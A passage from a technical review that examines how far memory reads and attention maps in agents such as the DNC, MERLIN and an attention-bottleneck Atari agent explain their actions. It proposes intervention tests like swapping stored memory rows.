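Across many episodes, Graves and colleagues averaged the rows for each goal letter and plotted the averages with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together. Averages for the same letter lay near one another, so the rows encode the letter consistently. Content lookup depends on this consistency to find the right goal when the cue arrives.

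### From decoding to planning

To find out whether the memory also contained the agent's moves, Graves and colleagues analysed 800 random episodes. For each episode, they selected the rows with a read weight above 0.01 at the cue and averaged their contents into a single vector. They used each row's contents from just after the network last wrote to it, which was up to about 60 steps before the first move. They then used logistic regression to predict each of the first five moves from this vector. Over 100 random splits of the episodes into training and test sets, it predicted the first move with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% for a baseline based only on the frequency of each move.

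"Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory" concluded that the network "had written its decision to memory before acting upon it" and had therefore learned to make a plan. Wayne and Graves similarly described the stored goals as "several subroutines in memory", one for each goal.

Logistic regression scores each move by a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and picks the move with the highest score. High accuracy on new episodes shows that a weighted sum can recover the move from the rows, but not that the network had chosen the move when it wrote them. Suppose a row records only that, of the two blocks mentioned in a constraint, one is in column 1 and the other is in column 3. A classifier could give one point to every move out of column 1 and one point to every move into column 3. The move from column 1 to column 3 would then get the highest score, two points,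 even though the row doesn't record a decision.

The 17% baseline cannot rule this out, because it uses no information about the goal or the board. The agent could see the board while the goals arrived, and the blocks could not move until the cue, so the network could have stored such facts. A fairer baseline would be the same regression trained on the raw constraints and the board. It would probably score below 89%, because a weighted sum of the raw inputs cannot look up a named block's position. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the computation the network had done by the time it wrote the rows.

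The timing of the first move supports the planning claim more strongly than the accuracy does. The agent makes this move at the same step as the cue, before the read vectors reach the controller, so the controller cannot retrieve the constraints, compare them with the board and then choose. The memory rows can affect the move only through $W_r$, which computes weighted sums, as the regression does. The network did not usually pass while it waited for the memory, because one very common first action would have pushed the frequency baseline well above 17%. If the rows influenced the first move, they must already have contained something that favoured particular moves.

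But the rows may not have influenced the action. The controller had received all the goals and the board, and its hidden state could have carried a preferred move for each goal. The write vectors come from the same hidden state, so the regression would recover the move from the rows even if the read had no effect on the action. Storing moves for ten goals in the hidden state would be difficult, and agents with only an LSTM did much worse on the puzzle. This explanation is more plausible for episodes with few goals.

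*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) shows that an agent can also keep a cue in its environment, such as in its own position, and that this is not visible in ordinary episodes. The agent in Mini-SHRDLU cannot do this, at least before the cue, because it cannot move any blocks.

The decoded vector may also differ from what the heads returned when the agent acted. A row with a read weight of 0.02 counted as much in the average as a row with 0.9. A row's contents could have changed between the last recorded write and the cue, since write weights below 0.01 didn't count as writes. In the worst case, 60 such writes with full erasing would remove about 45% of a row.

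Even a stored first move would not be a plan in the ordinary sense, because the network might work out one good move for each goal and choose the rest by looking at the board. The regressions for the second to fifth moves are relevant, but they don't settle the question because successive moves are related. An agent that has just moved a block from column 1 to column 3 is unlikely to move it straight back, so a vector that encodes only the first move also helps to predict the second. To establish that the network stores a sequence, one would have to show that the rows predict later moves better than the first move and the board do.

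### Swapping the stored rows

Settling the matter requires an intervention, and *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues the same for memory signals in brains and language models. For the first move in Mini-SHRDLU, a researcher could do a useful preliminary check without editing anything, by logging the controller's output and the memory term at the cue and seeing which of them favoured the chosen move.

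To test what the rows contributed, an experimenter would have to replace them. *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026) uses a suitable method on video models. It replaces the content a model receives from memory at one read with content from a valid but wrong memory, and leaves the query, the earlier memory and the model's weights unchanged. Random or blank content is less suitable because it lacks the structure of a real memory, so a change in behaviour might show only that the model had received something unfamiliar.

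In the block puzzle, the replacement rows could come from another episode with the same network. The experimenter would insert them just before the cue and keep the hidden state, the board and the read weighting as they were. Two such swaps would distinguish the rival explanations:

| What determines the move | Rows for different constraints, same board | Rows for the same constraints, different board |
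|---|---|---|
| A move stored in the rows | Move changes to suit the new constraints | Move changes to suit the other board |
| Stored constraints, compared with the current board | Move changes to suit the new constraints | Move stays the same |
| The controller's hidden state | Move stays the same | Move stays the same |

Swapping memory rows between boards is the decisive test. The experimenter would choose two boards on which the same goal calls for different first moves, both legal on either board. If the agent made the move that suited the board the rows came from, it would be acting on something it had worked out earlier. Repeating the swap after the first or second move would show whether the rows also held later moves.

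Graves and colleagues report no edit of this kind. Their supplementary material consists of a glossary, the full equations and two videos of unedited episodes. Shamshoum and colleagues varied the planning time, enlarged the memory and sharpened the content lookup, but did not change what the network had stored.

### Selected episodes

The Underground trace, the shortest-path video and the Mini-SHRDLU trace each show a single successful episode. On the Underground map, the networks got 98.8% of seven-step traversals right but solved only 55.3% of four-step shortest-path queries. An outward search in one successful episode is weak evidence of what the network was doing in the others.

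The memory-size test and the decoding of 800 episodes don't have this problem, but each describes one trained network. Graves and colleagues trained 20 networks from different random starting points for each experiment, and the others may have used their memories differently. Shamshoum and colleagues found large differences of this kind between shortest-path networks trained under the same conditions. Some kept a stable answer when given extra planning steps, while others depended on the exact number of steps and failed on larger graphs. Fine-tuning one of the failing networks with a random number of extra planning steps made it much less sensitive to the length of the planning phase.

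## Memory reads of MERLIN and other agents in 3D worlds

In the block puzzle, one controller wrote to the memory, read from it and chose the moves. MERLIN, which Wayne and colleagues built for 3D environments, divides these jobs between two modules. A memory-based predictor compresses and predicts what the agent senses, and it also writes to the memory. A policy chooses the actions and can read the memory but not write to it. Both modules have read heads, so interpreting a MERLIN trace requires knowing which module produced it. Most of the published traces come from the predictor.

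### What the predictor stores

At each step, the predictor receives the image, the agent's velocity, the previous action and reward, and sometimes a text instruction. It compresses these inputs, including more than 12,000 numbers for the image alone, into a state variable $z_t$, which has 200 numbers in the 3D tasks.

Before the new observation arrives, the predictor computes a prior, a probability distribution over $z_t$ based on its recurrent state $h_{t-1}$ and its latest memory reads $m_{t-1}$. It then uses the encoded observation $e_t$ to correct the prior into a posterior, and samples $z_t$ from that:

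$$p_t = p(z_t \mid h_{t-1}, m_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q_t = q(z_t \mid e_t, h_{t-1}, m_{t-1})$$

Its training loss has three parts. A reconstruction loss penalises errors in recovering the observation from $z_t$, and a return-prediction loss penalises errors in predicting the return, the discounted sum of future rewards. The third part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q_t$ and $p_t$, which is large when the observation requires a large correction to the prior. Wayne and colleagues found that the state variables became insensitive to reward when return prediction had a very low weight, and to the other inputs when its weight was very high.

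Every step adds one new row to the memory. In the 3D tasks, row $i$ has two halves:

$$M[i] = \Big[\,z_i,\;\; (1-\gamma)\sum_{t>i}\gamma^{\,t-i} z_t\,\Big]$$

The second half fills after the row's own time step, a process Wayne and colleagues call retroactive memory updating. In most of these tasks $\gamma$ is 0.96, so the next state variable has a weight of about 0.04 and each later one is weighted 4% less than the one before. About half the total weight falls on the next 17 steps, or just over a second of experience. A row that records a doorway can therefore also hold information about a goal the agent found behind it.

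The write trace is trivial under this scheme, because row 300 always dates from step 300. The memory has 1,350 rows, enough for a 90-second episode at 15 steps per second. In longer episodes the agent overwrites the rows that its heads have read least. A read weight thus identifies a moment in the episode, which a DNC read weight often doesn't. As in the DNC, the row can also contain older material, which enters through $h_{i-1}$ and $m_{i-1}$. The second half of the row describes what came afterwards. The read key spans both halves, so a high weight may reflect a match with either.

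Wayne and colleagues train the predictor separately from the policy because reward is a poor training signal over long delays. They backpropagate gradients through only 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds, so a reward cannot directly improve what the agent stored a minute earlier. They also block the policy's gradient from entering the predictor, so rewards affect the predictor's reads only as quantities to predict.

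### What reaches the policy

The order of operations within a step determines which reads could have influenced an action:

1. The predictor forms $z_t$ from the new observation, its recurrent state and its reads from step $t-1$.
2. The policy's own LSTM receives $z_t$, and the policy's single head reads the memory.
3. A small network combines $z_t$, the policy's recurrent state and the policy's read vector, and the agent acts.
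4. The predictor's LSTM receives $z_t$ and the chosen action, and its three heads read the memory.
5. The predictor writes $z_t$ to row $t$.

The predictor's reads at step $t$ come after the action at step $t$, so they cannot have caused it. Because the policy never receives the predictor's read vectors directly, these reads can affect the action at step $t+1$ only by changing $z_{t+1}$. They can also affect later actions if the policy reads a stored state variable that they helped to form.

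There is some reason to expect the state variable $z_t$ to carry useful information. One part of the return prediction takes both $z_t$ and the chosen action as inputs, so training encourages $z_t$ to include information about how the return depends on the action. In a maze, that could include which way to turn. However, the policy can ignore this part of $z_t$ or get the same information with its own read head.

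The policy's read head is more directly connected to behaviour, because its read vector enters the action network in the same step. However, the calculation that splits a DNC's output into a contribution from each memory row doesn't work for MERLIN, because its action network is nonlinear. A row's effect on the action depends on everything else the network receives.

Wayne and colleagues published reads from four tasks:

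| Task | Head | Cases examined | What the head read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card-matching game | Not specified | One game | The matching card's row, one step before the agent flipped that card |
| Navigation | Predictor's three heads | Five agents, at least 1,200 approaches to the goal each | Places ahead, doorways on the way, the goal |
| Reward valuation | Predictor's head with the highest weight | 50 episodes | Earlier memories of the object the agent was about to consume |
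| Latent learning | Policy's head | An example episode | A memory of the cued object from the first phase |

### The matching card

The card game has eight pairs of pictures face down on a four-by-four grid. The agent turns over one card at a time and scores when two consecutive cards match. Because the observation includes the previous action, each memory row stores a picture together with its position. Looking up a picture would therefore give the agent the position it needs next.

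At step 5 of the published game, the agent saw a picture whose match it had turned over earlier. The read weighting focused on the earlier card's memory row, and at step 6 the agent chose that card. The timing fits a choice based on a memory read by either module, because what the predictor reads at one step can influence the policy at the next.

But if the key resembles the current state variable, a content lookup will tend to return the row with the same picture, whether or not the policy uses the result. Examining games in which the agent read the right row and then flipped the wrong card could help show whether the policy uses it, as could editing the position stored in the row.

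### Three heads in a maze

In the navigation task, the agent searches a maze of up to seven rooms for a goal. Each time it reaches the goal, it restarts from a random place and must find the goal again. Wayne and colleagues found that one predictor head read memories of places just ahead of the agent and another read memories of the area around the goal. The remaining head alternated between memories of places on the way, particularly doorways near the goal's room. The researchers describe this as evidence of "hierarchical goal-directed behaviour".

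To classify the heads, the researchers matched each memory row to the agent's location when it wrote the row. At every step, they averaged these locations using each head's read weights and measured the distance from the average to the goal. They then numbered the heads by whether they read far from the goal, midway or close to it over the last 50 steps before the agent arrived. All five agents were tested on the same 200 mazes. The analysis excluded approaches shorter than 50 steps, as well as the first 100 steps of each episode, so that the agent had already visited the goal.

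This is much better evidence than a single episode, but it supports the distances more strongly than the doorways, which come from an illustrated trajectory. An average position can also fall where the head never read anything. If a head puts half its weight on a memory from beside the agent, ten units from the goal, and half on a memory from the goal itself, the average may lie five units away, and the head counts as reading from midway. Numbering the heads by distance guarantees some ordering in every agent, so the evidence depends on how clearly and consistently the distances differ. The numbering doesn't guarantee another result, that one head kept reading from places slightly closer to the goal than the agent was, all along the route.

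The larger difficulty is that these heads belong to the predictor. Retrieving what the agent saw on an earlier visit to the place just ahead helps predict the next image, and retrieving memories of the goal and the route there helps predict the return. The predictor also receives each action, so it can anticipate the route that the policy is already following. The same reads could therefore occur even if they played no part in choosing that route.

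The head analysis therefore shows that the predictor retrieved memories of likely subgoals. The doorways would be the agent's own subgoals only if the policy steered it toward them partly because of those reads, which the analysis doesn't test. Another plot, for one predictor key in one episode, shows that the head read most rows when the agent was near where it had written them. Retrieval by similarity to the current surroundings would produce that pattern even without subgoals.

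Decoding the goal's position from the predictor also doesn't show what information the policy had. Wayne and colleagues trained a small network to recover the position on a 15-by-15 grid from the predictor's state variable, recurrent state and reads. The average error was 1.67 units, counting horizontal and vertical distance together, compared with about 7.5 for always guessing the centre if goals were spread evenly over the grid. The error shrank as the agent made more visits. The predictor as a whole therefore held the goal's position, but two of the decoder's three inputs never reach the policy directly. Decoding from $z_t$ and the policy's own recurrent state and read would show what was available when the agent chose its action.

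Wayne and colleagues also built a version whose action network directly receives the predictor's recurrent state and memory reads, and it performed about as well. They preferred the divided design because it makes explicit that prediction and action are independent. The combined version would have been better for explaining actions from reads, since its goal and doorway reads would have a direct path to the action.

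### Objects with remembered values

In the reward-valuation task, the agent finds eight objects in an arena. Each is worth either +2 or −1 when consumed, and the values change between episodes. After the agent has consumed all the good objects, the same eight reappear in new places, so the agent can get more reward by remembering which were good.

Wayne and colleagues examined the agent's memory reads three steps before each time it consumed an object. They found the memory row with the highest read weight in any head and checked whether the agent had consumed the same object, a different one or none in the 15 steps after that row was written. The agent tended to read rows written shortly before it had consumed the same object.

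Treating this as the reason for the choice has two problems. Three steps is a fifth of a second, and the agent has probably been approaching the object for a while by then. The analysis also includes only approaches that ended in consumption, so it excludes cases in which the agent retrieved a memory of a bad object and turned away. Those cases are the most informative if remembered value guides behaviour.

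The method description also doesn't include a rule excluding recent rows. If the highest weight fell on a row no more than 12 steps old, the 15-step search would include the upcoming consumption, and the case would automatically count as "same". The result is more convincing if most of the selected rows were more than 12 steps old.

Wayne and colleagues tested what could be decoded from the memory row written three steps before the agent first consumed an object. A logistic regression on the row's retroactive half, which described later events, predicted whether the object was good or bad with 93% accuracy over 25,000 cases. The same method reached only 63% with the state variable in the first half, and that figure exceeded 50% because trained agents consumed more good objects than bad ones. The comparison shows only that the object's value was present in the retroactive half.

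### A memory from the first phase

The latent-learning task takes place in a T-maze with an object in each arm. In the first phase, the agent collects apples in the maze and can see the objects, which have no value yet. It then collects more apples in a long corridor. When it returns to the maze, the doors to both arms are closed, and a glass case holds a copy of one of the objects. The agent can open only one door. It gets 10 points if the object behind that door matches the one in the case and loses 3 points if it doesn't.

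At the start of this last phase, the policy's read head put its highest weight on a memory from the first phase, stored while the agent was approaching the same object. This is the most useful of MERLIN's traces for explaining an action, because the read belongs to the policy, occurs before the agent commits to a door, and retrieves the kind of information the agent needs. However, the trace comes from an example episode, without an edit to the memory row to test whether it affected the agent's choice.

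The accompanying decoder, a logistic regression, used the predictor's reads instead and identified the correct arm almost perfectly. Wayne and colleagues had removed the episodes where the agent didn't reach the goal, so in the remaining data the correct arm was always the one the agent chose. The decoder may therefore have recovered the object's location, the agent's intended turn or both. Failed episodes would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

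### Removing whole components

In lesion experiments, Wayne and colleagues removed parts of MERLIN and compared how well the resulting agents learned. Removing the external memory severely impaired learning, as did removing return prediction (so the predictor trained on observations alone) or the reconstruction losses (so it trained on returns alone). Removing retroactive updating mainly slowed learning and slightly worsened final performance.

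These results show that the components help an agent learn the tasks, but they can't establish what a particular read did. Removing the memory disables all four heads, so it doesn't distinguish the predictor's reads from the policy's. An agent trained without a component may also learn a different strategy from that of the traced agent, which had the component throughout training.

A narrower test would apply the swap from the block puzzle to a single predictor read. In the maze, an experimenter could replace the goal head's read vector with one from an episode with a different goal, while keeping the policy's read vector fixed. If the agent then headed for the other goal, the predictor's read would have affected the agent's route via $z_{t+1}$. If only the return prediction changed, the read was used for prediction.

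### Using reads to assign credit

In *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) gave memory reads a second function. They simplified MERLIN into the Reconstructive Memory Agent, which drops the prior and posterior but keeps the reconstruction and value losses and still writes one row to memory per step. Its policy receives the vectors from all three read heads directly, in the same step.

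In a basic test, the agent faces a coloured square for 5 seconds, collects apples for 30 seconds, and then has to pick the matching colour out of four. At 15 steps per second, the choice phase begins at step 526. In the published trace, one head's weight at that step was on rows from the start of the episode, when the agent was facing the square.

In a harder version, the agent must find the square itself. This is a credit assignment problem, because the reward for looking comes more than 30 seconds later. With a discount factor of 0.96, a reward 450 steps away shrinks to about a hundred-millionth of its size. Without discounting, the random rewards from the apples swamp the signal.

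The solution, Temporal Value Transport, uses the reads to find the past moments that deserve credit. It monitors the read strength, the number that sharpens a head's lookup. When the strength rises above a threshold, the algorithm takes the step $t'$ at which it peaks and adds a fictitious reward to earlier steps:

$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\,w_{t'}[t]\,\hat V_{t'+1} \qquad \text{for } t < t' - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

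Here $w_{t'}[t]$ is the read weight on the row from step $t$, $\hat V_{t'+1}$ is the agent's prediction of future reward just after the read, and $\alpha$ is a discount for the transfer. Suppose the predicted value is 10, $\alpha$ is 0.9, and the head puts weights of 0.5 and 0.3 on rows from steps 3 and 4. Those steps gain 4.5 and 2.7 points. The remaining weight of 0.2, on a row from ten steps ago, transfers nothing because that row is too recent. (The journal article prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its text and the pseudocode in the preprint, *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018), agree with the version here.)

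The agent learned to seek out the square with this algorithm and wandered at random without it. During training, the read strength began to reach the threshold before the agent reliably earned the final reward. Its reads were therefore focused enough to identify useful moments before it had learned to bring them about.

This tests the reads in a way that a plot cannot, because the read weights determine which actions training reinforces. If they had mostly pointed to irrelevant moments, training would have credited the wrong behaviour. A control that sent the same value to randomly chosen past steps would measure how much the choice of moments contributes. The success still supports the claim that strong reads tend to pick out events that help to predict reward, but it doesn't show that the reads determine the agent's action at the time of the read.

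In Hung and colleagues' key-and-door task, the agent can pick up a key in the first room, and after collecting apples it meets a door that opens only with the key. Walking towards the door is the best action whether or not the agent has the key, so it doesn't need memory to choose that action. Yet it reads memories from the first room when it stands at the door, because having the key determines how much reward to expect. The trace could therefore mislead an observer into thinking that the agent approached the door because it remembered taking the key. When the apple rewards varied little, even an LSTM agent without external memory solved the task.

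According to the preprint, the agent at first picks up the key by chance in a few episodes. It then learns to retrieve memories of the pickup at the door to predict the reward, and this retrieval sends credit back to the act of picking up the key. Reads used for prediction at the door therefore change the agent's behavior in the first room in later episodes. The agent learned just as easily with a blue key as with a black one, so the reads didn't depend on a visual resemblance between the key and what the agent saw at the door.

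Strong reads can also send value to irrelevant steps in tasks that don't need long-term credit assignment, which biases the agent's behaviour. Hung and colleagues add a small penalty for read strengths above the threshold to discourage this. The agent still did slightly worse with value transport than without it on a task that required remembering which direction went with each image.

### Reading single frames in Minecraft

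*Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* (Oh, Chockalingam and colleagues, 2016) describes agents whose memories are easier to interpret. They store the most recent frames, and each memory row depends on only one frame, with no contribution from a recurrent state. A read weight therefore shows exactly which frame the retrieved information came from. The agents use the read vector directly to estimate the value of each action.

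One of their tasks is a 3D version of the T-maze. A yellow or green block at the start indicates whether the agent should visit the red or the blue block at the far end of a corridor. The published trace is from FRMQN, an agent whose LSTM receives the previous memory read. FRMQN focused its attention sharply on the frame with the coloured indicator only when it reached the end of the corridor and had to choose.

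FRMQN could also have carried the colour in its LSTM. MQN is a simpler agent that, like the DNCs with feedforward controllers, has no recurrent state, and it forms its query from the current frame alone. It still chose correctly in 97.9% of episodes with a corridor of 30 blocks. Unless the current frame revealed the colour, MQN must have read it from memory.

Oh and colleagues report that MQN attended less sharply to the indicator than FRMQN and therefore made more mistakes in long corridors. The success rates only partly support this. The two agents were within two percentage points of each other at every tested length from 15 to 35 blocks, so less sharp attention was often good enough. They differed clearly only at 40 blocks, where MQN reached 77.2% and FRMQN 89.0%.

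Another task shows that similar reads can support different computations. The agent sees two rooms with coloured patterns and has to visit one block if the patterns match and another if they differ. MQN attended to both rooms before choosing, as if comparing them. It was right 99.0% of the time on the training maps but only 69.3% on new ones. Oh and colleagues think it had memorised blends of the training patterns, because a single read returns only a weighted sum of the two. FRMQN moved its attention gradually from one room to the other and reached 91.8% on new maps, which is consistent with a comparison over several steps. Because both agents attended to both rooms, their scores on new maps distinguish them better than where they attended.

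### Recent agents

The current view can give away the cue. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) includes agents that have to remember an object in a small grid maze. An agent with a context of five tokens and no retrieval head solved the problem by waiting a different number of steps depending on the object, so that the time encoded the cue. With a context of three tokens and no information about position or time, the agent took a different path for each object and could infer the cue from its recent observations. Neither strategy would appear in a memory trace, and a test that blanks a memory row would have to rule out both.

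*ELMUR* (2025) traces memory attention in a task where the agent sees a coloured cube and, after a blank interval, has to choose the cube of that colour. The write attention stores the cue in one of three memory slots. Several heads then read that slot repeatedly, with peaks near the choice, as one would expect of recall, but they also read it during the blank interval, when there is nothing to decide. Other heads stay almost inactive or attend to other slots. So the timing of a read is a weaker clue here than in the Minecraft corridor, where FRMQN read the indicator only at the end.

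*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) uses stricter comparisons. Its agent condenses its history into a few summary slots, which it can attend to alongside recent observations. Since a softmax gives some weight to every slot, the paper compares the attention on the summary with what an even spread would give, which is 25% for four summary slots and 12 recent items. The paper also trains a control agent whose slots always hold the same fixed content, and it measures performance while weakening or blocking access to the summary. In the key-and-door task, the agent attended to the slots more than the control did in every layer and every training run. Yet the amount of attention hardly depended on where the necessary information was. When only the summary still contained that information, the agent attended to the summary only marginally more than the position in the sequence would predict.

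## Agents that see only through an attention bottleneck

Mott and colleagues' Atari agent attends to the current image and the state of its vision network. It has no store of past events to search, so a bright spot on its attention map can't show that it recalled one.

### From the frame to an action

At each step, the agent processes a colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels:

1. A vision core turns the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells with 128 numbers each. It consists of convolutional layers followed by a ConvLSTM, an LSTM that keeps a separate state for every cell and updates it from neighbouring cells.
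2. The agent splits each cell's numbers into a key of 8 and a value of 120. It appends the same 64 numbers to both, a fixed code for the cell's position called the spatial basis.
3. A query network takes the policy LSTM's state from the previous step and produces four queries of 72 numbers each, one per attention head.
4. Each head compares its query with all 540 keys and applies a softmax over the grid. The resulting weights form the attention map.
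5. Each head then sums the 540 values, multiplied by their weights, into an answer of 184 numbers.
6. A small network combines the answers, the queries, the previous action and the previous reward. The policy LSTM, which has 256 units, receives the result, and its output determines the action probabilities and a value estimate, a prediction of future reward.

For head $n$, with query $q^n$ and with $K_{ij}$ and $V_{ij}$ as the extended key and value of cell $(i,j)$, steps 4 and 5 are

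$$A^n_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q^n\cdot K_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp(q^n\cdot K_{i'j'})}, \qquad a^n = \sum_{i,j} A^n_{ij}\,V_{ij}$$

This is nearly the same lookup as in the DNC. It uses the inner product instead of the cosine, so a long key can attract weight even if it points in a slightly different direction from the query. It has no separate strength parameter, because a longer query already sharpens the focus.

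The agent forms its queries before it sees the new frame, since they depend only on the policy LSTM's previous state. Mott and colleagues call this top-down attention. The attention map still responds to the frame because the keys are computed from it. If a query matches ghosts, the bright spot on the map moves with the ghost.

Without the spatial basis, shuffling the grid's cells would not change the answer, because a sum over the grid discards position. Each of the basis's 64 channels multiplies a wave down the height of the grid by a wave across its width, such as $\cos(\pi u i/h)\cos(\pi v j/w)$ for a grid of height $h$ and width $w$. The values include these channels, so the last 64 numbers of each answer are averages of the waves, weighted by the attention map. These averages describe the map's coarse shape, which gives the policy rough information about where it looked. A DNC's read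 vector contains no such location information unless the controller wrote it into the row.

This also means that two maps can give the same answer only if they have the same coarse shape. An answer has 184 numbers and a map has 540 weights, so by the same count as for a DNC read, the weights can still change in at least 355 independent directions without affecting the answer.

### Scanning paths and trip-wires

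Mott and colleagues trained the agent on 57 Atari games and looked for recurring patterns in the maps. The bright areas most often covered the player's character, enemies, power-ups and the score.

In Ms. Pacman and Alien, which show a maze from above, attention moved from the player's character along the corridors it might take next. When a ghost was on one path, the attention or the agent followed another. The researchers describe this as forward planning or scanning.

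Other games produced attention patterns called trip-wires. In Space Invaders, the agent kept a spot of attention on each side of its ship, and when a bullet crossed one, it moved the other way. In Breakout, attention spread around the ball and then narrowed to a point on its path. When the ball crossed that point, the agent moved towards the ball.

The word "trip-wire" implies that the ball crossing the attention spot triggers the agent's move. But the agent could instead be timing its move by the ball's distance from the paddle, which would look the same on video. Shifting the attention spot without changing the ball's path could distinguish these explanations. If the crossing is the trigger, the agent should move earlier or later to match.

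The researchers also asked whether a head was looking for a kind of object or a place. The inner product splits exactly into a content part ("what") and a position part ("where"):

$$q\cdot K_{ij} = \underbrace{q_{\text{content}}\cdot K^{\text{content}}_{ij}}_{\text{what}} + \underbrace{q_{\text{position}}\cdot S_{ij}}_{\text{where}}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the spatial basis at that cell. They coloured a cell red if the content part was larger and blue if the position part was, and faded the colour where the attention weight was low. The colour reached full strength when the two parts differed by log 10 (about 2.3), a tenfold difference in weight. In Enduro, a racing game, one head scanned the horizon with a query that mixed content and position, then switched to content once it was tracking a car. Another attended to the area just ahead of the player's car, mainly by position. A third mostly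 tracked the player's car and the score by content.

The split is exact, but the colours can mislead, because adding the same amount to every cell doesn't change the softmax output. Suppose the content part is 7 everywhere, and the position part is 4 at one spot and 0 elsewhere. The weights then depend only on position. But the content part exceeds the position part by 3 at that spot, so the map shows it in full red, as if the head were responding to an object. Subtracting each part's average over the grid before comparing them would correct this.

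### A fish pasted into Seaquest

Atari games are predictable, so an agent might memorise a sequence of moves while its attention happened to fall on sensible objects. To rule this out, Mott and colleagues pasted the image of a fish, one of the enemies in Seaquest, into the frames. The fish appeared from the left at the start of an episode, which never happened in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The shot had no effect because the fish existed only in the pixels. The agent then turned back and fired again.

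Since only the pixels changed, the fish caused both the shift in attention and the shots. The policy sees the frame only through the four answers, so information about the fish must have passed through the attention step. This is stronger evidence than the unedited traces of the DNC and MERLIN, although it comes from one illustrated sequence.

Cells near the fish also respond to it, so the brightest cells in the attention map may not have supplied the information. Setting the attention weights on the fish's own cells to zero and repeating the episode would show whether the agent needed those cells.

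### Comparing the maps with blurred frames

For a second check, the researchers blurred the frame around one point at a time and measured how much the output changed. If $X$ is the original frame, $X'_{ij}$ the frame blurred at point $(i,j)$, and $\pi$ the action probabilities, the saliency of that point is

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\pi(X'_{ij}) - \pi(X)\big\|^2$$

They made a similar map for the value estimate. In their Ms. Pacman example, policy saliency was highest around the player's character and matched one attention head. Value saliency matched the head that scanned paths further ahead.

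The agreement indicates that the attended regions affect the agent's output, to the extent that blur-based maps are reliable. The comparison is visual, with no score for the overlap. The blur also affected only the last frame, after more than 200 unblurred ones, so the agent could still use anything its recurrent layers had retained from earlier frames.

The match with the value estimate matters for the claim about planning because the value estimate helps train the agent but doesn't choose its moves. If the scanning head mainly served that estimate, it would raise the same doubt as MERLIN's predictor heads. The policy was also sensitive to points on the path the agent was about to take, which suggests that looking ahead had some role in choosing actions, though over a shorter distance. Silencing the scanning head and counting how often the agent ran into ghosts would test the planning claim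 more directly.

### Removing the small weights

A softmax gives every cell some weight, so the dark areas of an attention map might together supply much information. Mott and colleagues set every weight below 10% of the head's maximum to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the trained agents 15 times on each of four games. The agents achieved 88 ± 11% of their normal score in Breakout, 89 ± 13% in Ms. Pacman, 116 ± 29% in Seaquest and 98 ± 12% in Space Invaders. None of these clearly differs from 100%, though the uncertainties are large enough to allow a modest loss in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

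This sufficiency test supports the view that the bright areas are enough for the agent to play about as well as before. A necessity test would remove them instead.

How much weight the cutoff removes depends on how the weight is spread across the map. If one cell has a weight of 0.3 and the other 539 share the rest equally, each has about 0.0013, and the cutoff removes 70% of the total weight. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 100 cells, the cutoff removes none of it. The researchers found both sharply focused and diffuse heads, so for some heads the result leaves a large area that the agent may have been using.

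### Queries that ignore the policy's state

To test whether top-down queries matter, the researchers trained two variants on seven games. One used queries that were learned in training and stayed fixed during play. The other had no queries and weighted each cell by the length of its key. Scores are percentages, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score.

| Game | Top-down queries | Fixed queries | Key length |
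|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pacman | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |

Mott and colleagues give medians of 541.1% for top-down queries, 274.7% for fixed queries and 274.5% for key length. The medians of both variants are essentially their Enduro scores, and Enduro is a tie. The individual games are more informative, and top-down queries did clearly better in five of them. (The researchers count six, which would have to include Enduro.)

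Seaquest is the exception. The researchers say this is because enemies there follow a very specific pattern, so the game requires little sequential decision-making. Variation between training runs may also have contributed, since the same top-down design scored 546.5% on Seaquest in their main experiments, though that is still well below the fixed-query result.

The comparison shows that control over attention helps an agent learn most of these games, but it provides no evidence that a particular attention map explains a particular action. The two variants also produce attention maps, which would need the same checks.

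### What one cell contains

Each cell in an attention map draws on about 20 times the area of the screen that it occupies on the map. Neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart, so each occupies a square of 8 by 8 pixels. With the kernel sizes that Mott and colleagues list, the convolutional layers give each cell a view of 20 by 20 pixels, and the ConvLSTM's 3-by-3 kernel widens it to 36 by 36. If the brightest cell is next to a ghost, the agent may therefore be getting information about the ghost from that cell.

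The ConvLSTM also passes information between neighbouring cells over time. With a 3-by-3 kernel, information can move one cell per step, so it could cross the 20-cell width of the grid in 19 steps. The agent repeats each action for four frames, so 19 steps take 76 frames, or a little over a second of play at 60 frames per second. Trained agents may make much less use of this than the architecture permits.

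In Breakout, the cell at the supposed trip-wire could contain the ball's speed and direction before the ball gets there. The agent could then be using that cell to track the ball's approach, and the crossing itself would have no special importance.

Each attention map shows where the agent took information from at one step, but the policy LSTM has its own memory, so a decision may depend on many steps. In a version of the T-maze shown on a screen, for example, the map at the turn would show nothing about the road sign that determined which way the agent went.

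### A re-implementation with static maps

George's (2021) master's thesis, *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, shows that the architecture doesn't always produce attention maps that follow the game. George trained the agent on Pong, Enduro, Pacman and Breakout, and it mastered only Enduro. The thesis built on code from *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Lovering, 2019), a re-implementation for a reproducibility challenge.

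In Enduro, the brightest regions of the agent's attention maps hardly moved, though the maps sometimes covered the scoreboard or the player's car. A blur-based saliency map for the same agent followed the oncoming cars and the curve of the road. The policy was therefore sensitive to parts of the scene that the attention maps didn't appear to track.

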